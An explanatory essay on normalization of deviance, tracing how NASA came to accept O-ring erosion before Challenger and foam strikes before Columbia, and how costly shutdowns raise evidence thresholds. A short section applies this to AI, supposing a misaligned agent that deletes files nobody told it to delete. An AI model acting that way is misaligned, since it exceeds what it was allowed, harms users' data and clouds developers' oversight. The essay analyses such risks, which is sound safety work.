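# Normalization of deviance and rising standards of evidence when a shutdown is costly

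## What normalization of deviance means and how a decision to stop works

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization gradually accepts, through repeated official decisions, a condition that its own standard once treated as a fault. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA continued to launch the Space Shuttle even though rubber seals in the booster rockets repeatedly came back damaged. Safety specialists have since applied the term to aviation, surgery and other hazardous work. The process bears on the broader question of how much evidence of danger an organization demands before it halts an operation that is expensive to halt.

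Vaughan used "normalized" in a fairly narrow sense. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explained that NASA's engineers and managers first took the damage as a sign of danger and then, in an official decision, reinterpreted it as acceptable. The group has to see the fault, study it and sign off on it, so the term does not cover a fault that nobody notices or that one person quietly ignores.

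"Deviance" first refers to hardware that departs from what its designers predicted. Outsiders apply the word to people's conduct later, usually after a disaster. In an interview with Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that behavior outsiders consider deviant can become normal to insiders, and that this can happen in a family as well as in an agency as large as NASA.

### A cycle of five steps

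In NASA's records on the booster rockets, Vaughan found one sequence repeating:

1. A sign of danger appears. A part comes back from a flight in a state that its designers did not predict.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger in writing and class the fault as an increased risk.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They inspect the part, run tests and calculations, and usually find a local cause that they can fix.
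4. Officials accept the remaining risk, again in writing.
5. The shuttle flies again.

When a later flight brought new damage, reviewers compared it with the damage that the previous review had accepted, although the original design allowed for none. Human Factors 101's *Normalisation of deviance* (2016) quotes Vaughan's line that "what began as a break in the pattern becomes the pattern". Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes each decision as logical and uncontroversial to the people who made it, while the total accepted damage grew.

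Suppose an elevator is meant to stop level with the landing, but one day it stops a centimeter low. An engineer replaces a worn part, works out that nobody will trip on a step of less than two centimeters, and signs a form recording that limit. Some months later the gap is a centimeter and a half, which is within the limit. Then it is two and a half centimeters, which exceeds the limit but is only slightly more than the elevator has already run with safely. After two years the elevator stops five centimeters low every day, although nobody ever decided that a gap of that size was safe.

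NASA's reviewers did not go back to the original standard, partly because the first acceptance changed how they judged every later case. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on NASA's loss of a second shuttle, traces the same history in two separate faults. Once engineers had concluded that the design could tolerate some damage, they took the next instance as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted. They added it to their "experience base", the record of what had flown and survived, which the board likened to an elastic waistband.

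The original standard also gave reviewers little help in judging damage. The designers had predicted none, so the standard didn't specify how much was too much, whereas the last review provided a figure and a calculated margin. Vaughan recounts in her chapter of a NASA volume (2006) that the engineers' first calculations showed the design could take more damage than they had yet seen, so damage could increase further before anyone had to justify it. Reviewers also considered the incidents one at a time. An increase from one centimeter to one and a half looks small, and no meeting's agenda included the total increase from zero.

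The pattern of incidents also reassured the engineers, whether damage was rare or constant. If several clean flights followed a damaged one, they believed they had fixed the problem (what Vaughan calls a mixed signal). If damage occurred under freak conditions, they thought it unlikely to recur (a weak signal). If it occurred on every flight, they considered it normal for the machine (a routine signal).

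### Rule-breaking, negligence and learning

The usual explanation of such a history is that managers knew the danger and took the risk for gain. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" view, in which a manager breaks a rule whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty, given the chance of getting caught. For example, an elevator owner might know that the brake is worn but keep the elevator running because the repair would cost more than the likely fine.

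Vaughan expected to find this at NASA. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the shuttle case because the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster had reported rule violations. She closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations and discovered, in the thirteenth month of the project, that the managers had complied with NASA's rules. The commission had misread the agency's language. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, gives the example of the "waiver", a formal, documented procedure that commissioners took for a reckless waiving of requirements. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

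Vaughan's argument allows for some amoral calculation. She cites the Ford Pinto, whose maker weighed the cost of a redesign against a monetary value for the lives it would save. But she also cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who found evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. The distinction matters because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who calculates but will do little to deter one who believes he is following the rules.

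On Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers believed that they were following the rules. Popular accounts often leave this unclear. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes normalization of deviance as a process in which departures from safety protocols become ingrained. That description fits many workplaces, where people knowingly take shortcuts, like the walkers in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* who wear muddy tracks across the grass of a park although they know where the paved path is.

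Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, sharply objected to her conclusion, arguing that the word "mistake" trivializes the decision and hides who was accountable for it. Allinson pointed to Vaughan's own evidence that top officials had purposely weakened NASA's internal safety system, and argued that obedience to rules excuses nobody when lives are at stake. Much of this disagreement arises because Allinson and Vaughan are discussing different people. Vaughan's records are good evidence that the engineers and middle managers who assessed the boosters thought them safe to fly. They don't show that the executives who cut the safety staff were blameless, and Vaughan also holds top decision makers responsible for how their policies affected the people below them.

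Negligence is a failure to take ordinary care. An elevator owner who leaves the inspector's letters unopened is negligent. At NASA, people examined the boosters after each flight, analyzed what they found and presented it to their superiors. In the NASA volume, Vaughan therefore rejects negligence, carelessness and complacency as explanations. More diligence of the same kind would have produced more reviews, each starting from the previous one's result.

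It is much harder to tell normalization apart from learning that a standard was too strict. Designers often set their first limits without operating experience, and some of those limits turn out to be stricter than necessary. A group that discovers this will also accept what it once rejected. Suppose the elevator's manufacturer tests how passengers, including wheelchair users, cope with small steps, establishes that one centimeter is harmless, and publishes that as the new limit. If the elevator then stops a centimeter and a half low, the owner still has to take it out of service. The manufacturer knows that it has changed the standard, can explain why, and holds later cases to the new limit. NASA's engineers changed their standard without noticing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they understood what was happening to the damaged parts but never why. A run of good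 outcomes is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because the elevator with the five-centimeter step can also run for a while without injuring anyone.

### The decision to stop

Here, a shutdown means halting any operation in progress or about to start, such as a launch or the running of a reactor, a fleet of aircraft or a computer system. Whoever decides seldom knows for certain whether the operation is dangerous, and so may stop something safe or let something dangerous run. Stopping something safe wastes time and money and may hurt people who depended on it. These losses begin at once, and everyone can see who ordered the stop. Wrongly letting an operation continue usually does no harm that day, because most dangerous systems work most of the time.

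The evidence threshold is the probability of danger at which an organization will stop. A family that smells smoke at night should leave the house even if a fire is unlikely, since they would lose only a few minutes of sleep. Intensive care staff reasonably want stronger evidence before they evacuate, because the move could kill patients. Worse consequences from stopping can thus justify a higher threshold, and decision theory has a formula for how much higher.

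Organizations rarely state their threshold for stopping as a number, so outsiders have to infer it from what they stop for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults such as defective wiring that had a clear connection to the loss of a vehicle. It kept flying when it was unsure what damage meant. This record suggests that NASA took danger seriously but had a threshold that ambiguous evidence could hardly reach.

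A warning sign that once halted an operation can stop doing so for two reasons, which are hard for an outsider to tell apart. People may require a higher probability of danger before they stop, or they may believe that the same sign indicates a lower probability. Normalization of deviance mainly changes what people believe. NASA's engineers thought there was little danger; they did not announce that they would tolerate more. The cost of stopping affects the probability people require, though it may also influence the beliefs of those who badly want to continue.

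The burden of proof is separate from the threshold of proof. It determines whether those who want to continue must show safety or those who want to stop must show danger. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, and the threshold is "beyond reasonable doubt." The burden matters most when the evidence is too weak to prove either safety or danger. For example, an elevator that makes a strange noise keeps running if someone must first show that it is unsafe, but stays shut if an inspector must first show that it is safe.

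NASA's formal process placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, since the engineers responsible for each component had to find it an acceptable risk before every launch. In practice, the burden could shift to those who objected. The Online Ethics Center's teaching material on Roger Boisjoly, a contractor's engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, describes NASA as putting the burden on those who believed flying was risky. Vaughan shows how this can happen without anyone ordering it. By tradition, NASA's engineers used only rigorous quantitative analysis in launch decisions and left hunches to the laboratory, a practice that had served the agency well in the Apollo program. Once a favorable analysis was on file, anyone who doubted it needed quantitative evidence to overturn it, and the engineers could not interrupt the schedule for the tests that might have produced that evidence.

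### Production pressure, near misses and structural secrecy

Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on safety decisions. In an example from IRMI's *Normalization of performance deviations*, a construction worker has only a stepladder that is too short and knows that the supervisor cares about the day's output. This pressure can exist without anyone giving an improper order. According to Vaughan, NASA engineers knew the schedule was important without being told. The pressure also affects what people find out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA gave time and money to problems it had already classed as serious. A fault classed as less serious was therefore less likely to get the study that might have changed its classification.

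A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. People can read it as proof that the system is robust or that it is vulnerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission whom Allinson quotes, argued for the second reading with the example of a bridge built to bear three times its expected load. He said that if an ordinary load cracks a beam one third of the way through, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The bridge then has no safety factor, though an optimist might say it still has a safety factor of three.

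Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Vaughan stresses in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the recurring faults, but senior people lacked an independent view of how serious the faults were. The agency vetted each launch in a four-tiered review that was open and adversarial by design, yet reviewers at every level depended on the project engineers for their data and analysis. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and its outside safety panel visited only at intervals, so the extra layers of review added little evidence.

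### Why the question arises for AI

These problems can arise with artificial intelligence because an AI system can be costly to shut down and hard to diagnose. When a company uses an AI model for programming or customer service, a shutdown stops that work, and the employees who used to do it may have left. If many companies rely on the same model, a shutdown causes losses for all of them as well as for the developer that has to decide on it.

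The danger here is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Its signs may be ambiguous. For example, an AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, might delete files that nobody told it to delete. It may have misread an instruction, another program may have failed, or the deletion may have served an unintended aim. The developer can seldom tell which from a single incident. If the developer adjusts the model and the next thousand runs are clean, the result is what Vaughan calls a mixed signal. The developer may also find it harder than NASA did to notice a shifting baseline, because the shuttle's designers had specified that the seals should suffer no damage, and few developers could describe the proper behavior of a general-purpose AI model so exactly.

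## How the accepted damage to Challenger's O-rings grew

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two booster rockets in Utah and sent them in segments by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where workers stacked the segments. Each joint between segments, called a field joint, had to contain burning gas under high pressure. A rim on the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a groove on the lower one (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap. The second ring was a backup for the first. Putty on the inside of the joint shielded both rings from the heat.

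The designers wrongly expected ignition to tighten the seal. Gas would push the putty toward the rings, compressing the air in front of it, and the air would force the first ring into the gap. The pressure would also bend the tang and clevis toward each other and squeeze the rings harder. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas even to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage, according to *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) by the presidential commission on the disaster (the Rogers Commission).

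### The joint opens, 1977–1980

In September 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The test was mainly meant to check whether the case would hold, and it did. But the joint's tang and clevis bent apart instead of together, which engineers named "joint rotation," and the gap at the first ring widened by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm).

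Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, but did not consider it evidence of a design flaw. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall (Dunar and Waring, 1999), the test had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure, and they leaked only in the last few. Thiokol therefore concluded that the repeated cycles had worn out the rings and that the joint itself was sound. It believed that careful assembly, with thin metal shims to keep the parts tight, would prevent leaks in flight.

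Some of Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his superior, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable," partly because the opening joint could lift the second ring off its sealing surface and leave the first without a backup. The Commission found no reply to Miller. Ray also consulted two O-ring manufacturers, and one told him the gap was larger than any its engineers had dealt with.

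Marshall's managers accepted the joint mainly because full-size motors kept firing on the ground without leaking. They also deferred to Thiokol, because Marshall's specialists knew liquid-fuel rockets better than solid-fuel ones. The ground firings were weaker evidence than they seemed because engineers crawled through the motor before each one and packed extra putty into the joints, which they did not do before a flight. In 1980 a committee certifying the shuttle asked NASA to fire motors at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that its completed and scheduled tests were enough.

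### The first erosion and the lost backup, 1981–1983

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. This remained the deepest erosion found on a primary O-ring in any field joint that NASA recovered. Thiokol traced the damage to a hole in the putty, and Marshall expected to prevent more holes by refrigerating the putty before assembly. Marshall told headquarters about the erosion but did not raise it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight or enter it in its problem-tracking system.

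NASA meanwhile had to decide whether the second ring really was a backup. In November 1980 it had classed the joint as "Criticality 1R," meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that the joint had a redundant part. In the same document, NASA conceded that nobody could verify that the second ring would seal once the pressure passed 40 percent of its expected maximum. After new tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray had been right, and on December 17 they removed the "R." Program rules required systems this critical to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch.

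The written case for continuing to fly cited the tests and the good record of the Titan, a military rocket with only one O-ring in each joint. But the Titan had tight-fitting insulation that kept most of the gas away from its ring. The reclassification should have prompted a new look at the danger, but it hardly changed anyone's estimate of it. Many of the managers who approved the change did not believe that they had lost the backup. Glynn Lunney, who handled the waiver in Houston, testified that he expected the second ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Thiokol's paperwork still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

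### A limit for erosion, 1984–1985

In February 1984 the boosters from the tenth flight came back with erosion in two primary O-rings, one in a field joint and one where the nozzle attaches to the booster. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight on that basis and explicitly accepted that some erosion might occur.

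The accepted erosion had gone from none to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests on rings with 0.125 inches cut away supported a larger margin. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that 0.125 inches was about two and a half times the worst damage in a field joint. These calculations addressed whether a damaged ring could still seal, but not how to keep out gas that should never have reached it.

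NASA's leak test was making the damage more frequent. Technicians pumped gas between the two rings to check that they were in place. In early 1984 they raised the pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch (psi), because at lower pressures the putty could hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and after ignition the holes directed hot gas onto the rubber. Thiokol and NASA knew this but wanted to be sure that the rings were seated. For the nozzle joints, the Rogers Commission found damage on 12 percent of flights at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi.

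The January 1985 shuttle flight launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas leaked past primary O-rings before they sealed, a fault called blow-by, and left jet-black soot in the grease behind them. For the first time, heat also reached a secondary O-ring. In an 18-page analysis, Thiokol identified cold as a contributing factor but judged the condition acceptable, describing the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Marshall reduced the analysis to one chart for its presentation to headquarters and left out any mention of temperature.

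Thiokol then ran a bench test of how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a booster, the second ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

### The launch constraint of July 1985

In June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from a shuttle that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second ring had held but had also eroded. Marshall responded in July with a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until engineers either solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy, who imposed the constraint and had the authority to lift it, waived it for six flights in a row.

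Mulloy and his engineers blamed the leak test. Technicians had tested the nozzle joint at only 100 psi, so the putty could have hidden a bad ring. The engineers planned to use 200 psi from then on. Their prediction of 0.090 inches had also assumed that the ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not made him doubt the similar analysis for the field joints. He answered that the field joints already received the 200 psi test. One Marshall document described the constraint as covering all O-ring anomalies, but Marshall's report tracking erosion of the field joints, one of which later failed on Challenger, listed no such constraint.

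Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint required him to address new damage at the next review and confirm that it was within NASA's "experience base." In practice, then, a rule against flying had become a requirement to discuss the damage. Dunar and Waring quote a 1988 interview in which Mulloy said that if anyone made a fatal error of engineering judgment, it was accepting a destroyed first ring and a damaged second one.

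On August 19, 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of the O-ring damage. Erosion had been found in 5 of 111 primary O-rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. The presenters called the lack of a good backup in the field joint "most critical" but advised NASA to keep flying during a redesign that would take 27 months. They did not discuss the bench test, and Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures.

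Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, had warned his superiors in July that a field joint could fail and kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force with only five full-time engineers from a workforce of 2,500. Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" In December, Marshall's engineering director wanted long-standing problems closed, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring items although nobody had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, so Challenger flew five days later without even a recorded waiver. Mulloy later called the listing a clerical error.

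### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the pad might fall to 18°F overnight. They arranged a telephone conference with Marshall and Kennedy, which the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) reconstructs from testimony. In the main discussion, which began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Boisjoly argued that the cold would harden the rubber and make it move into the gap too slowly, and that by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to help. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in previous experience.

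Marshall's managers found several weaknesses in the evidence. A flight in October 1985 had blow-by at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight had been far blacker and more extensive, but when they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Four motors had fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F without blow-by, and O-rings in a test fixture had sealed at 30°F. Aerossurance also notes that Thiokol was arguing for a new temperature limit with data it had previously used to support launches. Mulloy objected to inventing a launch rule the night before a flight and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

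Some of this was fair, since nothing in the data showed that 53°F was the point where the seals became unsafe. But the ground motors had extra putty, the fixture did not reproduce how the joint opened, and Thiokol's bench test had shown rubber failing to spring back at 50°F. Lund testified that his team did not know how far below 53°F they could go. This was his main argument, and it did not require proof that cold caused blow-by.

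George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents then made the decision without the engineers.

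At 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster of Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that the company recommended launching. He argued that the first ring could withstand three times the erosion of the January 1985 flight, and that the second would seal if the first did not. NASA had officially stopped counting on the second ring three years earlier. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked for other views and heard none. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, had told his boss that it was too cold to launch, but he did not say so on the call.

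Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Lund said that he had always had to defend the readiness of his hardware, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the change only days later. Marshall's managers denied it, saying that they had asked ordinary, searching questions and had never told Thiokol to withdraw its advice. The best evidence against them comes from William Riehl, a Marshall engineer on the call. In notes that Dunar and Waring quote, he asked whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol did not.

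Nobody could have met such a demand for proof. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail. A claim that cold joints always leak would therefore have been false. The engineers could at most have shown that a leak was too likely, and they had not calculated a probability.

### The risk at 31°F

The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. After the accident, the Rogers Commission plotted the undamaged flights as well. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in their field joints, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above, excluding one whose boosters were lost at sea. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 250.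 A University of Waterloo teaching page presents the case as an example of the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

That page draws on a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who used every flight with recovered boosters. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for how the chance of an event varies with some other quantity. Here p is the probability that any one of the six first rings in the field joints shows heat damage, and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

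log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The left side of the formula is the logarithm of the odds of damage, so a ten-degree drop roughly triples those odds. The formula gives each ring about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F and 26 percent at 53°F. At 31°F, the temperature when Challenger launched, the chance is 82 percent, or about five damaged rings out of six. The statisticians also fitted a version that recorded only whether a flight had any damage, and again found strong evidence that temperature mattered.

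Most damage did not lead to disaster, because gas had to get past the first ring and then the second. Allowing for these further steps, Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent. If NASA had waited for 60°F, it would have been about 2 percent. The 31°F figure is the median of a range of plausible values, and the mean is at least 16 percent. Only seven flights had damaged field joints, and 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so the estimate assumes that the fitted curve holds at temperatures where nobody had data.

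The stronger leak test could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights came after its introduction. But only two of the 11 warmer flights with the same test had damaged field joints. The statisticians were working after the accident, so they knew to examine temperature. Their methods were standard, though, and a National Academies committee later used the same O-rings as a worked example when it advised NASA on ranking critical parts.

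NASA's managers had started from a very different estimate. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he calculated, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. These estimates cover every cause of loss on an ordinary flight, so they can't be compared directly with the 13 percent, which covers one type of joint on one cold morning. The shuttle program lost two vehicles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' figure. The managers' estimate made any warning easier to dismiss. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 can accept that cold makes a flight a hundred times more dangerous and still think the risk is only 1 in 1,000.

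### Communication, pressure or procedure

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed poor communication. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the launch constraint, its waivers or Thiokol's first recommendation. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 that night and discussed the weather at sea, but did not mention the O-rings. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

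Thiokol had commercial reasons to please NASA. According to Dunar and Waring, NASA had announced a month earlier that it would seek a second supplier of boosters. Thiokol's contract offered up to 14 percent of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for safety. But Mason testified that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him.

The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the same evidence in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) and disagreed that communication was the root of the problem. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people who had the relevant information. It also criticized NASA's goal of 24 flights a year and accepted that Congress shared responsibility for that goal. The record supports the committee on communication. NASA's deputy administrator attended the 1984 review that accepted erosion,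 and headquarters heard almost the whole history in August 1985. Better reporting might have stopped this launch, but Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers had most of the facts for years and kept recommending flights.

Vaughan argues that these people believed their own analysis and had accepted the damage one step at a time under NASA's procedures. Aerossurance quotes her as writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'," a comparison Feynman had made and the Commission had adopted. Much of the testimony supports her. Thiokol's engineers had themselves found the January 1985 damage acceptable. Mulloy said that nobody had ever advised him to stop flying until the erosion was fixed. Ebeling, who privately thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, admitted that he had not told the right people. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the lower end of the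 right booster, where the joint was about to fail. They did not report it, because NASA had no limit for the booster's surface temperature.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, disputed that the launch complied with the rules. That night he told Marshall's managers that the boosters were qualified for use only down to 40°F, so the forecast ruled out a launch regardless of the 53°F limit. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, since so large a mass of propellant would stay warm for hours even at 100 degrees below zero. In his memoir, *Truth, Lies and O-Rings*, he also accused some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful after the accident, but that is not evidence that they expected a disaster.

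McDonald's objection weakens the claim that everyone followed the rules, because Mulloy's reading of the 40°F limit left the O-rings with no protection from cold. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, but it apparently did not. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Reinartz may have broken another rule by not passing on the results of the teleconference.

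Vaughan's account still explains the years of continued flights better than the Commission's does. It is less complete for the final night, when Lund first judged the launch unwise and then changed his mind within hours. Mason recalled that it became clear during the caucus that rings with an eighth of an inch cut away had still sealed in tests, which he considered important. Thiokol had run those tests at ordinary temperatures, so the results could not have resolved Lund's concern about the cold.

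## How foam strikes on Columbia became a maintenance matter

After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and resumed flights in September 1988. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. At launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and damaged the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, the shuttle broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

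The tank needed foam because it held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the outside and fallen onto the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. But the foam itself came off in pieces as small as popcorn and as large as a briefcase.

### A rule that no flight met

NASA's specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except normal surface wear as the foam heated up. The designers therefore required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. Tiles covered the underside, and some parts of the heat shield were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail. The front edges of the wings had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tougher composite.

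Debris damaged Columbia's tiles on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA replaced more than 300 of them. Engineers said afterward that they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had expected that much debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no later mission met the design requirement against shedding debris either. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

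Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. The ramp shed foam on about 10 percent of the flights with good enough pictures to tell. NASA usually classed a serious loss of foam as an "In-Flight Anomaly," which meant that a named group had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The grounds for closing these anomalies changed over time:

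| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | The ramp lost a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without addressing why the foam came off |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Foam loss extended into the ramp | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Debris hit the tiles 159 times | Launched the next shuttle before closing the anomaly, for the first time |
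| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off, and the orbiter had the largest area of tile damage yet | One office accepted the risk; another said there was no safety issue |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Foam damaged a large area of tile | Called the damage "in-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | Debris hit the orbiter 308 times | Tried fixes over nine flights, then accepted a return to the usual level of shedding |

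By the early 1990s, NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair that technicians made between flights. This was an easy step because even before the shuttle flew, NASA had expected to replace tiles and had budgeted time and money for it, so foam damage added to an existing job.

The clearest warning came in December 1988, from debris other than foam. Material from a booster's nose cap struck the shuttle Atlantis, leaving 707 gouges and knocking off a tile. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminum plate. The mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, told the board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate. NASA switched to a better nose-cap material and closed the issue, but the orbiter remained just as vulnerable to strikes from other debris.

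### What "in-family" meant for the next review

NASA introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" after Challenger so that unusual problems would get more attention. An in-family problem was one engineers had already experienced, analyzed and understood. An out-of-family problem fell outside the expected range or had never occurred. But managers could also approve a fault that exceeded its limits as in-family if it had happened before, so the classification depended on earlier flights rather than the original design.

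Foam had come off so often that almost any new loss resembled an old one, but engineers did not really understand why it came off. Tests after the accident cast doubt on their main explanations. Once engineers had called a strike "in-family", meaning a known and understood problem, the next reviewers spent less time on it, and anyone who wanted to reopen the matter had to contradict a conclusion that colleagues had already signed.

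NASA also blurred the distinction between two other labels. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. "Accepted risk" meant that a problem did pose a threat, but its cause was unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not fit the second definition, since foam came off on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable pictures.

### The strike on STS-112 and the Node 2 deadline

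On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on mission STS-112, a piece of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the left bipod ramp. It hit a ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. A panel chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, declined and instead assigned the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

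An action did not have to be finished before the next launch. The panel set a deadline of December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was due on November 10. It later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight, STS-107, which delays had pushed back behind STS-113. NASA therefore planned two launches before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying on October 31. His slides stated that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the chance of another loss was no higher or lower than before. They also stated that the ramp's design had not changed, which was incorrect. A large piece of foam had just come off, so an unchanged chance of losing more was hardly reassuring.

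The 112 flights were also much weaker evidence than they appeared. Flights on which the ramp stayed intact provided no evidence about the damage a large piece of it could do, and the slides listed only three earlier ramp losses. Even if each such loss had a one-in-three chance of destroying a shuttle, there would be about a 30 percent chance that all three were harmless.

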